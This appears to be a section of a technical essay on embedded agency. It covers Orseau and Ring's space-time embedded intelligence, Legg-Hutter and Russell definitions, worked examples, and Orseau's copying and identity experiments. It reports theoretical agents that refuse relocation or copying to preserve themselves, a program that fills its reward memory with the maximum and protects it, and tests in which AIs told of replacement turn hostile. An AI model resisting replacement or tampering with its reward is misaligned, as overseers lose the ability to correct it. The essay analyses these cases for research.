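Orseau and Ring's agents have no choice about where to keep their memories, but trained agents sometimes store theirs in the world without anyone intending it. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained two agents in a T-shaped maze, where a patch of sand or grass at the start showed which way to turn at the end. Only one agent had an internal memory, but both found the reward at least 97% of the time.

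Déletang and colleagues suspected that the agent without an internal memory was using its position as a memory, by walking along the wall on the side where it would have to turn. To test this, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway through. The agent with an internal memory still turned the right way 99.6% of the time. The other agent's success rate fell to 10.7% after grass and 0.4% after sand. The push had replaced its record of the correct turn with a false one, so it usually went to the wrong end. Observation alone would not have revealed this difference between the agents.

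Memory in the world can also reduce what an agent has to remember itself. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a different observation came earlier. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she sees the fold, she knows she has seen the page unfolded before. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one observation from that history without losing any information about what comes next.

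In one experiment, simple learning agents had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid while seeing only the cells around them. Each agent's capacity was the number of weights it could adjust for each action. When the shortest path was visible on the floor, an agent with 16 weights earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Without the path, these agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. Some also benefited from landmarks, random paths and even a path that veered away from the goal. In another experiment, each agent left a fading trail as it moved and received no reward for using it. The trail significantly reduced the capacity needed at only one of the sizes tested, so the evidence that agents benefit from records they make themselves is weaker.

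These results depend on nobody tampering with the records. An artifact must guarantee something about the past with probability 1, so if another person might have folded the page, the fold would not be an artifact and the theorem would not apply to it. Martin, Mince and colleagues leave the study of partly reliable records to future work. In their theory, they remove artifacts from an environment by adding noise until no observation guarantees anything about the past. An environment that sometimes forges the agent's records would have the same effect.

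## How is intelligence defined when the world computes the agent?

In all the models so far, a machine outside the world runs the agent's code. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring let the environment run it instead. Their earlier papers worked out what particular agents would do, while this one defines a score for any program that someone could put into a world. The program with the highest score counts as the most intelligent.

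Orseau and Ring build their score from two older definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg's covers every computable environment but ignores how much computation the agent uses. Stuart Russell's accounts for the limits of a real machine. Both definitions keep the agent separate from its environment, so Orseau and Ring first combine them and then move the agent inside the environment.

### Scoring an agent in every environment

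Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, developed his measure with Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe an agent by its policy $\pi$, where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. The agent's value is then

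$$V(\pi, h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h) \sum_{o} \xi(o \mid ha)\,\big[\, r + V(\pi, hao) \,\big]$$

and its intelligence, written $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is this value before anything has happened. The calculation is almost the one that defines AIXI. AIXI's equation takes a $\max$ over actions at every cycle, while Legg's averages over the actions that the agent would really take. It can therefore score any agent, good or bad. It needs no horizon function because $\xi$ now includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An equivalent way to write the score is

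$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$.

For example, suppose the only environments were the two possible programs for the lever machine from the first section, with weights 1/8 and 1/32, and each reward were divided by ten so that ten cycles could earn at most 1.

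| Agent | Total under the short program | Total under the long program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls right | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Tosses a coin at every cycle | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.063 |
| Always pulls left | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.094 |
| Tries right once, then keeps to the better lever | 0.54 | 1 | 0.099 |

The last agent is AIXI's choice for this case, and AIXI has the highest score over the full set of environments. Legg and Hutter note that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can play only chess, which is just one fairly complex environment among many.

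Luck adds little to an agent's score on this measure. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. The player gets the note by saying yes, but in the 13th round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no in that round and live. Intelligent players die in this environment but still score higher overall, because the simpler environments in which the pattern continues have more weight.

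An agent's score depends only on its actions, not on how much computation it needs to choose them, so AIXI can rank highest even though it never finishes computing.

### Finding the best program for a real machine

Russell's definition is older than AIXI. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argued that AI needed a standard that some real program could meet. A perfect chess player always makes the best move, but a program that searches for that move may take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on time. They proposed looking for the best program instead of the best action, because designers control the program.

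Their model has a machine $M$ that runs a program for one short time step, passes on whatever action the program has produced, and moves to the next step. If the program hasn't decided yet, the machine does nothing or repeats the last action. The world does not wait. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that the machine can run, and let $p(q)$ be the probability that the program will face environment $q$. The bounded-optimal program is

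$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{q} p(q)\, V(\ell, M, q)$$

where $V(\ell, M, q)$ is the utility of everything that happens when $M$ runs $\ell$ in $q$, and $\arg\max$ picks the program for which the sum is largest. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules on that computer.

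One of Russell and Subramanian's theorems concerns a machine that must act by a fixed deadline, such as a mail sorter that has to route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three routines for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish in time. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the best program runs only the second routine. The third gives better answers but finishes too late. An extra two seconds, or a fast enough processor, would make the third routine the best choice, so a program is bounded-optimal only for a particular machine.

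### Joining the two definitions

Orseau and Ring find it straightforward to merge the two. They take the broad range of environments from Legg and the limited machine from Russell, and they let the program rewrite itself. At every cycle, the policy $\pi_t$ has $\tilde t$ steps of computation and $\tilde l$ bits of space, and in that time it must produce both an action $a_t$ and the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run next. If it fails, the machine uses default values. The best agent is the initial policy with the highest value:

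$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde t, \tilde l}} V(\pi_1, \text{empty history})$$

$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1} \rangle} \pi_t(\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1} \rangle \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid h a_t)\,\big[\, \gamma_t\, u(h a_t o_t) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h a_t o_t) \,\big]$$

Here $\Pi^{\tilde t, \tilde l}$ is the set of policies that respect both limits. A general utility function $u$, between 0 and 1, replaces the reward, and the horizon function $\gamma_t$ returns, with weights that add up to 1. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of $\rho$ as a universal prior adjusted for what people already know about the world. Legg's measure doesn't allow this adjustment, because a score meant for every possible agent shouldn't favour our own world, but a team that wants to build one good agent has no reason to ignore what it knows.

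In this equation the policy responds only to the last observation, $o_{t-1}$. The whole history $h$ still appears because the environment and the utility function depend on it, but the agent no longer receives it. To remember an observation, the agent has to write it into its next policy, where memories share the same $\tilde l$ bits as the code. A program with elaborate reasoning therefore has less room for memories.

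Finding the best policy is incomputable, as with AIXI. But the best policy itself, unlike AIXI, is a computable program that runs within its limits.

The agent is still separate from the world. The environment responds to actions without access to the policy that produced them, so it could not offer the Simpleton Gambit. It also cannot alter the agent's memory.

### Moving the code and memory into the world

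Orseau and Ring call the next version space-embedded, because the agent now shares its storage with the environment. For now, they drop the limits on time and memory. A device outside the world runs the agent's code and delivers the full result at once, however much computation that takes.

At each cycle the agent produces an ordinary action $a'_t$ and a candidate for its next policy, $\pi'_{t+1}$. The environment receives both and returns an ordinary observation $o'_t$ together with the policy that will actually run, $\pi_{t+1}$:

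$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a_t = \langle a'_t, \pi'_{t+1} \rangle} \pi_t(a_t \mid o'_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t = \langle o'_t, \pi_{t+1} \rangle} \rho(o_t \mid h a_t)\,\big[\, \gamma_t\, u(h a_t o_t) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h a_t o_t) \,\big]$$

The only change to the formula is that the next policy is now part of the environment's output rather than the agent's. The environment may return the candidate policy unchanged, alter it, or replace it with an unintelligent one. In the 2011 version, the environment could rewrite the agent's code, but the agent kept a true record of its past. Here the policy includes the agent's memory, so the environment can falsify that too.

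Orseau and Ring then notice that the equation never uses $a'_t$ or $\pi'_{t+1}$ separately. Nothing depends on where the action ends and the candidate policy begins, and the same goes for the environment's reply. If a robot's camera takes a picture, the result is that some bits in the robot's memory change. If the robot moves an arm, something in the world has read some other bits. The environment can do all this by reading and writing the agent's space, so actions and observations no longer need channels of their own:

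$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h \pi_t \pi'_t)\,\big[\, \gamma_t\, u(h \pi_t \pi'_t \pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h \pi_t \pi'_t) \,\big]$$

The agent and the environment now take turns changing the same block of memory. The outside device runs the current contents, $\pi_t$, and leaves the block in a new state, $\pi'_t$. The environment then changes that state to $\pi_{t+1}$. The history $h$ is the list of all earlier states.

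A space-embedded agent can predict that its engineers will install a new sensor next week, because the engineers and the memory they will alter are both part of the environment. Older models such as AIXI and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine cannot represent this event. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that outsiders could offer a Gödel machine new code along with a proof that the change is worthwhile. But the machine could reject that code, whereas people who reprogram a computer usually change its code directly.

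### No agent is best in every world

Once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent does as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. Orseau and Ring prove this by showing that for any agent $\pi$, there is an environment that at every step gives a reward of 0 to $\pi$ and 1 to every other agent.

The environment has to identify $\pi$ by its code, so it could give 1 to a program that behaves exactly like $\pi$ and differs only in a line that never runs. It also has to store which program it started with. If it checked only the current code, $\pi$ could escape the penalty by changing that line.

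Such an environment is impossible in the dualistic framework, where two programs that take the same actions must get the same rewards. In that framework, some agents do eventually perform as well as any other. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) constructs one for deterministic computable environments. The agent's performance becomes optimal on average over time, at least for some ways of discounting the future, though it may never stop exploring completely. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes another, called Inq, that approaches optimal behaviour in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as it plans only a limited distance ahead. Neither agent is computable, and no computable agent could do the same.

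These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because they compare the agent only with the best that any agent could do from its current position. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal, since no other agent could do better from inside the trap. In Orseau and Ring's environment, the agent does not meet even this standard, because any other program in its place would be earning 1, although the agent has made no mistake that a better policy would have avoided.

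The result rules out an agent that is best in every environment, but there can still be one that is best on average, and the definitions in this section use only the average. An environment that singles out one program has to contain a description of that program. If the program is 1,000 bits long and has no shorter description, the environment is also about 1,000 bits long, and its weight under a universal prior is around $2^{-1000}$. Doing badly there barely lowers the most intelligent agent's average. An environment that singles out a very short program can have much more weight, so doing badly there can lower the average more.

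In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) later studied environments with a similar power. These environments can simulate the agent and base its rewards on what it would do in situations that never arise. The researchers also average the agent's performance over all such environments that are suitably well behaved. They argue that a high average would show that the agent can reflect on its own behaviour, because an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever determines its rewards.

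### Letting the environment run the program

The space-embedded agent still has an oracle. Its code can be as computationally demanding as AIXI's, and the world pauses until the answer is computed. Orseau and Ring remove the oracle in the last step.

In the previous equation, $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ was the probability that the device would turn the block of memory from $\pi_t$ into $\pi'_t$. The environment now does this work, so they replace the term with a probability $\rho'$ that belongs to the environment:

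$$V(h \pi_t) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \rho'(\pi'_t \mid h \pi_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h \pi_t \pi'_t)\,\big[\, \gamma_t\, u(h \pi_t \pi'_t \pi_{t+1}) + V(h \pi_t \pi'_t \pi_{t+1}) \,\big]$$

Both sums now describe the environment, first running the agent's code and then doing everything else. There is no reason to keep them apart. Orseau and Ring merge the two half-steps into one, call the combined probability $\rho$ again, and arrive at their final definition:

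$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\, \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \,\big]$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of states before step $t$, $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including it, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of initial programs that are at most $\tilde l$ bits long. Someone chooses the first state, $\pi_1$. The environment produces all the others. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* writes the value more compactly, as an expected total of weighted utility:

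$$V = \mathbb{E}_\rho \Big[ \sum_t \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) \Big]$$

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau framed the definition as the question of how best to initially set the bits in a computer's block of memory, given a realistic environment that contains the computer.

The definition no longer includes the time limit $\tilde t$, which was needed to stop the computation on an outside machine. The program now gets however much computation the environment provides, and $\rho$ already describes how much that is. A program that computes for too long is still allowed, but the world keeps changing while it runs, and its value is lower if this leads to worse outcomes. The program may also find ways to get more computation, such as arranging for someone to cool its processor or move it to a faster computer. These changes raise its value to the extent that they lead to higher utility. AIXI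 and the Gödel machine can't predict effects of this kind.

A length limit is still needed, but only for the initial program. After the first step, the agent can grow to any size the environment allows. The initial program starts without any observations of the world, and a longer one can contain ready-made responses to more of the situations it might meet. If each addition increases the value a little, no finite program is best. With a limit of 1,000 bits, there are fewer than $2^{1001}$ candidates, so at least one has the highest value. Orseau and Ring consider the limit realistic because it corresponds to how much code programmers are willing to write. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary.

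The definition also avoids a problem with AIXI, which no computable world can contain. The new agent is a finite string of bits, and a computable environment can run any number of those. Finding the best string is incomputable, but nothing inside the modelled world has to do this search.

### The agent as a tape and as a pattern

Orseau and Ring offer two ways to picture such a world. The first is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on long tapes according to a fixed table of rules. One tape holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other, with no special interface and no fixed moment for the agent to act. Several agents could each have their own tape.

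The other picture is a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a fixed rule sets each cell according to the cells around it. With a limit of 10,000 bits, the designers could choose the starting state of a 100-by-100 square of cells, which is the initial program. The cells outside the square may start in any state, and the same rule applies to every cell.

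Suppose a small pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 at every step as long as the heart keeps its shape and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, come in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart can be expected to last longest. Orseau and Ring expect that a big enough square may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently.

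It may also get by without doing so. In the Game of Life, simple patterns called eaters can absorb a glider and then return to their original shape. If gliders came only along a few predictable paths, a heart with eaters in the right places might outlast a heart with a brain. Under the definition, that arrangement would then be the most intelligent program for that world. More varied threats would favour programs that can learn.

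The survival agent's goal was to keep all of its original code intact, whereas here everything around the heart can change, and the designers might not object if the heart itself moved. Orseau and Ring point out that the agent may drift away from its first cells and that its boundary with the rest of the world may soon blur or disappear. They suggest that, after the first step, $\pi_t$ is best understood as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function evaluates. This window can be as large as the whole grid. For example, a different utility function might count every live cell on the grid, while the designers still control only their 10,000 bits at the start.

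The same agents are possible in both pictures, because any universal computer can simulate any other. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), which also models the agent as something its environment simulates, relies on this fact. The Game of Life is a universal computer, so any program that fits on the agent's tape has a counterpart on a large enough grid.

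### Two programs and two horizons

A small example shows what the definition covers and what it leaves out. A computer in a dangerous place has room for one of two programs. "Idle" takes no precautions. It receives a reward of 1 at every step it survives, and its chance of surviving each step is 0.9. "Shield" uses its first step to build protection and receives no reward for that step. After that, it receives a reward of 1 at every step it survives. Its chance of surviving each step, including the first, is 0.99.

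The designers have to decide how much each step counts. In Orseau and Ring's numbering the first step with a score is step 2, since step 1 is the initial program, but the sums are easier if the scored steps start at 1. With weights of $2^{-t}$, so that each step counts half as much as the one before, the values are

$$V(\text{idle}) = \sum_{t \ge 1} 2^{-t} \times 0.9^t = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

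$$V(\text{shield}) = \sum_{t \ge 2} 2^{-t} \times 0.99^t = \frac{0.495^2}{0.505} \approx 0.49$$

Idle is the better program because shield gives up the first step, which carries half of all the weight, and living longer can't make up for that.

Now let the weights be $0.05 \times 0.95^{\,t-1}$. They also add up to 1 but fall by only 5% per step:

$$V(\text{idle}) = \sum_{t \ge 1} 0.05 \times 0.95^{\,t-1} \times 0.9^t = \frac{0.045}{0.145} \approx 0.31$$

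$$V(\text{shield}) = \sum_{t \ge 2} 0.05 \times 0.95^{\,t-1} \times 0.99^t \approx 0.78$$

Shield now comes out well ahead of idle because the first step carries only 5% of the total weight, while about 60% falls after the tenth step. Shield has a 90% chance of lasting that long, compared with 35% for idle. If the weights shrink by a constant factor at each step, the ranking flips when that factor is about 0.74.

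A different utility function can also change the order. Suppose the designers care only about whether the program is intact, so shield gets credit for surviving its first step. Idle's values stay the same.

| What the designers value | How fast the weights fall | Idle | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | By half at each step | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Earnings | By 5% at each step | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Survival | By half at each step | 0.82 | 0.98 |

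Neither program's code, behavior or risks change from row to row. The values belong to whoever is choosing between the programs. The programs themselves contain no utility function or horizon, and they don't compare one future with another.

Orseau and Ring point out that the utility and horizon functions in their definition determine which initial program is best, but that the program need not represent them. Russell and Subramanian had taken the same view of bounded optimality. They describe the utility function as "external to the agent and its environment" and say that it sets the problem the designer has to solve. AIXI, by contrast, calculates expected reward in order to act.

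This makes some of the earlier questions, such as when an agent dies, harder to ask. Orseau and Ring had counted an agent as dead once it stopped pursuing its utility function. Idle never pursued one, so it is unclear what would count as its death. They now list "What does it mean for an agent to live and to die?" among the questions their framework lets people discuss, along with who the agent is and where its boundary lies. The answers depend on which part of the world one calls the agent.

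Self-delusion also looks different under this definition. If the utility function reads a reward stored in the agent's memory, the best initial program fills that part of the memory with the maximum and then protects it. The program does exactly what the designers' formula ranks highest, so it isn't deceiving anyone. The designers could avoid this by having the utility function read more of the world and score the part they care about, but they would then face Hibbard's problem of finding John Smith's health, here in a mass of bits.

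### Ranking programs from the outside

An agent trying to predict the world it lives in seems to face a circular problem, because its own computation is part of that world. To work out what will happen, it would have to predict the result of the calculation it is still running, and that calculation uses time and energy, which changes the outcome.

Orseau and Ring say that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely". The definition scores each possible initial program by what would follow if the environment ran it, without specifying how an agent should reason about itself. A program that tries to simulate itself in full detail, including the simulation, and never finishes still has a definite value. That value is probably low, because the environment keeps changing while the program is stuck. Another program might do well with a rough model of itself, for example that it usually needs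 an hour to plan a route. A third might have no self-model. The best program deals with self-reference to whatever extent is useful in its environment, and the definition doesn't need to specify that extent.

Idle and shield are a small example of this. Their values came from survival probabilities given in advance and did not depend on what either program believed about its own future.

The ranking can avoid the circle only because it takes place outside the world. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that real programmers are not outside it. They write that genuine choice belongs to those who set the initial program, but also that the programmers are themselves part of the environment, so the agent is ultimately a product of the world's initial conditions. One could also ask which environments were most likely to have produced a given intelligent program. This question doesn't arise in the older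 framework, because the agent already exists at the first step.

The definition therefore states what the builders of an advanced AI want, but not how to get it. They would need to know $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), the circularity returns as soon as an agent inside the world uses the definition to choose its own successor, because the agent has to rank future versions of itself using the same reasoning it would pass on to them.

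## Is the definition too general to be a theory of intelligence?

In their final definition, Orseau and Ring look for the block of bits that leads to the most utility when placed in the world at the start. The block needs no inputs, outputs, goals or way of choosing. Some people objected that this loses the essence of agency, which is to receive inputs and respond to them. Orseau answered them in his interview with Muehlhauser.

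He replied that a framework with inputs and outputs also counts a stone as an agent, one that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value, much like the simpletons of the 2011 papers. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that the standard definitions of agent and environment are symmetric, so swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Under these definitions, a chess server qualifies as an agent just as much as the chess player does.

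Orseau added that the real world has no clear units either. An AI that can duplicate itself and spread its parts over many computers and robots is hard to identify as a single thing with inputs and outputs. Goldstein and Salib (2026) raise the same problem for law in *How to Count AIs*, arguing that when an AI causes harm, the first legal question is which AI did it. This is hard to answer because AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and because even today a "single" agent is often several instances based on different models.

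These replies show that the older framework is no better at saying what an agent is. But the definition is also supposed to measure intelligence, and a stone gets the maximum score if utility is 1 for as long as a pattern survives and nothing threatens the pattern. Legg's measure guards against this by adding up results over every computable environment. The variety matters because when the lever machine could run only two programs, always pulling left scored almost as well as the best agent. Orseau and Ring's definition keeps this variety only if its $\rho$ covers many possible worlds. The more $\rho$ concentrates on one familiar world, the more the score measures suitability for a single job.

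### Few assumptions, few theorems

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model "seems to capture all problems of embeddedness", but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. They don't elaborate, though they praise a rival model for having an algorithm that can approximate its ideal agent, which suggests they want a theory to provide one. The 2012 definition comes with no method for approximating the best program.

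Orseau and Ring concede that, for narrow AI, their framework might be a step backward from Russell's, because it absorbs the loop of actions and observations into the environment and makes the agent's actions harder to reason about. They think the tradeoff is worthwhile for general AI, because real agents are subject to the world that computes them.

The paper also proves very little. Its one impossibility result, that no agent does at least as well as every other in all environments, applies to the space-embedded model, where an outside device still runs the code. The paper has no theorem about what the best space-time embedded program is like. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he and Ring wanted a framework closer to the real world, not one where theorems are simple to prove. He said that if the framework is hard to work with, the real world is to blame.

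The real world is only part of the reason it is hard to prove anything about the best program. The generality of the utility function is another. Suppose $p$ is any program within the length limit, and utility is 1 at every step if the initial program was $p$ and 0 otherwise. The definition allows this because utility may depend on the whole sequence of states, including the first. Then $p$ is the best program, whatever it does and whatever the world is like. So we can't prove anything about how the best program behaves without first restricting the utility function. Hutter could prove things about AIXI because he had fixed reward as the utility and chosen a universal prior.

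Anyone who wants results therefore has to put assumptions back. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Save the princess a tale of AIXI and utility* proposed doing this with what they called a special case of "the Orseau-Ring framework". The proposal assumes a specific computer architecture with a known set of states and a channel for inputs, which Orseau and Ring had taken out.

### Depending on a model of the universe

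The ranking of programs also depends on $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that they know too little about it. A small error in $\rho$ can change which program ranks first. With slowly falling weights, the program "shield" beat "idle" by 0.78 to 0.31, assuming that idle had a 0.9 chance of surviving each step. If the environment were safer and that chance were 0.99, idle would be worth 0.83 and the designers would have picked the wrong program. The order changes at about 0.986.

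AIXI also starts from a prior, but it corrects that prior as it makes observations. The designers in the 2012 definition use their prior, $\rho$, only once, before their program has observed anything. The best program will probably be one that learns if $\rho$ covers many possible worlds, but if $\rho$ is narrow and wrong, the designers may choose a program that cannot recover from their mistake.

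Orseau and Ring answer that the framework at least shows what we would need to find out. Their example is that our universe lets intelligent agents persist as patterns "through large stretches of space and time", partly thanks to protective skulls. The dualistic framework guarantees this persistence by assuming that nothing can interfere with the agent's reasoning. In the embedded model, $\rho$ has to include it as a fact about the world. This seems a fair defence of the definition as a statement of the problem, though the definition doesn't tell a programmer what to build.

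### Which part of the computation is the agent?

The 2012 paper leaves open which part of the overall computation defines the agent's identity. It mentions the initial program, the utility function and the horizon function as candidates.

The heart pattern in the Game of Life shows that whether an agent survives depends on what defines it. Suppose the environment builds an identical heart elsewhere on the grid and then destroys the first. If the initial program defines the agent, it may have died long before, when its cells first changed. If the utility function defines it, a function that checks only the original cells returns 0, while one that searches the whole grid for the pattern still returns 1. The horizon function only weights each later moment by how much the designers care about it. In each case, someone outside the world decides what counts as survival.

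The same freedom appears in work unrelated to AIXI. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) treats an agent and its environment as interacting parts of one dynamical system. It notes that one can in principle divide that system in any way, whether or not the parts have nervous systems. It adds that the usual mathematics for such systems is not enough when agents can perish.

### Agents that can be copied

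Orseau next studied identity through agents' choices in two 2014 papers, *The Multi-slot Framework* and *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*. He presented them together in a talk, *The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014). His test offers a rational agent a reward for an action that has some other consequence, such as moving its software to another body. If the agent refuses a reward it would otherwise want, the consequence must have broken its identity, because the agent that gets the reward is not the one that acted.

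The world in this model has slots that can each hold one agent, and a slot is roughly a robot body. The environment can copy an agent from one slot to another or delete it. The agents do not interact, but each has to predict a future in which there may be several versions of itself. They are again ideal agents, like AIXI.

An agent that can be copied needs a rule for which future observations count as its own. Orseau lists several possibilities, including the observations made in its present slot, by its first copy, by every agent with a common ancestor, or by any agent with a particular pattern in its memory. He works out the consequences for two informed agents, which are given the true environment. The copy-centred agent values the futures of all its direct copies equally. One can read this as caring about all of them, or as expecting to become one of them without knowing which. The slot-centred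 agent values only the future of whichever agent occupies its own slot. Ordinary AIXI can also operate in this world, although it is given no information about slots or copies.

In the first experiment, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of $R'$ or move to an identical robot for a reward of $R$. To move it, the machine stops the agent's program, transfers its entire memory, and erases the original. In the second experiment, the machine copies the agent first. The copy receives $R$, while the original receives 0 and is then deleted.

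| Agent | Agrees to move | Agrees to copying with later deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | If $R > R'$ | If $R > R'\,\dfrac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ |
| Slot-centred | Never | Never |
| AIXI | If $R > R'$ | If $R > R'$ |

The slot-centred agent refuses both offers because its slot ends up empty. The copy-centred agent doesn't mind moving, but it treats the second offer as a coin toss between the reward and death. If it agrees at every step, half of its value comes from the copy that receives $R$ and carries on, and the other half is worth nothing:

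$$V_{\text{copy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R + \gamma V_{\text{copy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{stay}} = \frac{R'}{1-\gamma}$$

The first value is higher when $R$ exceeds the threshold in the table. The threshold is 11 times the agent's usual reward when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 101 times when it is 0.99, because a higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the future rewards the agent could lose.

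AIXI accepts the second offer as readily as the first. After ten copyings, the environment has deleted ten agents, and the one left remembers ten rewards and no deletion. It therefore never expects to be the one that is deleted. Orseau asks whether this is an "anthropic bias". It is closely related to the overconfidence of survivors that Martin and colleagues later described, but it isn't clearly a mistake here. One agent always remains, and the total reward across all the copies is $R$ per step, so a designer who added up the rewards would agree with AIXI.

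Orseau also puts the choice to people. You are offered a deal in which you will be put to sleep tonight in a grey room and duplicated. The left copy will wake in a blue room and receive $100,000, and the right copy will wake in a red room and be painlessly killed. Many people would presumably refuse. If someone had already forced you through this on 1,000 nights, without the money, and you had woken in the blue room every time, would you accept the deal tonight? Would you still accept if you learned that this time the left copy would go to the red room?

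A slot-centred agent that has to learn about its world can end up in a similar position. Orseau restricts its hypotheses to worlds that copy agents and later delete one of the two copies. In some of these worlds, the copy that survives is the one that keeps its slot. The agent cannot see which slot it is in, so surviving many copyings looks the same to it as living in such a world. An agent that has never been copied will refuse copying, but one that has been forced to accept it for long enough will go on accepting. Orseau describes this identity as "defined by habituation". A copy-centred agent with the same hypotheses does not acquire the habit and behaves just like its informed version.

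Orseau concludes that identity is about what an agent predicts its future will be, and that different agents have different notions of identity. The experiments support the second point well. Each agent applies a rule for counting futures that its designers supplied or its experience happened to favour, and none discovers whether teleportation is really survival.

The talk ends with an environment in which prediction seems strange. At every step, it duplicates every agent, showing 0 to the first copy and 1 to the second. After 20 steps there are about a million copies, one for each possible sequence of 20 bits. Some copies seem to have been playing chess and others driving cars, but nothing they do affects which sequences occur. Orseau leaves open how AIXI would behave there.

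The slots solve only part of the problem posed in the 2012 paper. They fix each agent's boundary in advance, whereas in the embedded model the boundary can blur after a single step. The copies also can't interact. Meulemans and colleagues study copies that do. In their example, two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent treats its own choice as evidence of its twin's, so it cooperates. In *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues (2023) study a more practical use of copies, in which an agent duplicates itself to do a single task better or more efficiently. No copy needs to know which one it will become if only the task matters.

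### Identity as a matter of degree

Gabriel Leuenberger applied the 2012 value equation to identity more directly. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, he replaces the policy with a "mind-state", an encoding of everything in a brain at one moment, and takes $\rho$ to be a universal prior updated on the agent's present mind-state. The agent doesn't know where that state lies in the sequence of all mind-states, so it has to average over the possible positions. Its expected utility then becomes a weighted sum over every mind-state $b$, as judged from the present one, $a$:

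$$V(a) = \sum_b w(b \mid a)\, u(b), \qquad w(b \mid a) \approx 2^{-K(b \mid a)}$$

Here $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ when given $a$. A future mind that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. There is no point at which a mind stops being the same agent, so moving, copying and gradual change differ only in degree. A stranger also gets some weight, because two human brains have a lot in common.

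Leuenberger's approach needs no slots, but it depends on a series of approximations. The formula for the weights holds only up to constant factors, which could be large, and he leaves some of the properties he relies on to future research. Designers also can no longer choose the utility function freely, since $u$ now measures the pleasure minus the suffering in a mind-state.

People who test AI systems already make assumptions about identity. *The artificial self*, a LessWrong essay, notes that researchers sometimes provoke hostility in simulated environments by telling an AI that a newer model is about to replace its weights, as if this were like death. It argues that human notions can carry over in many different ways to things that people can copy and edit. Orseau's agents are an example, since a deletion that is fatal to one agent doesn't matter to another.

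### Learning inside a bigger world

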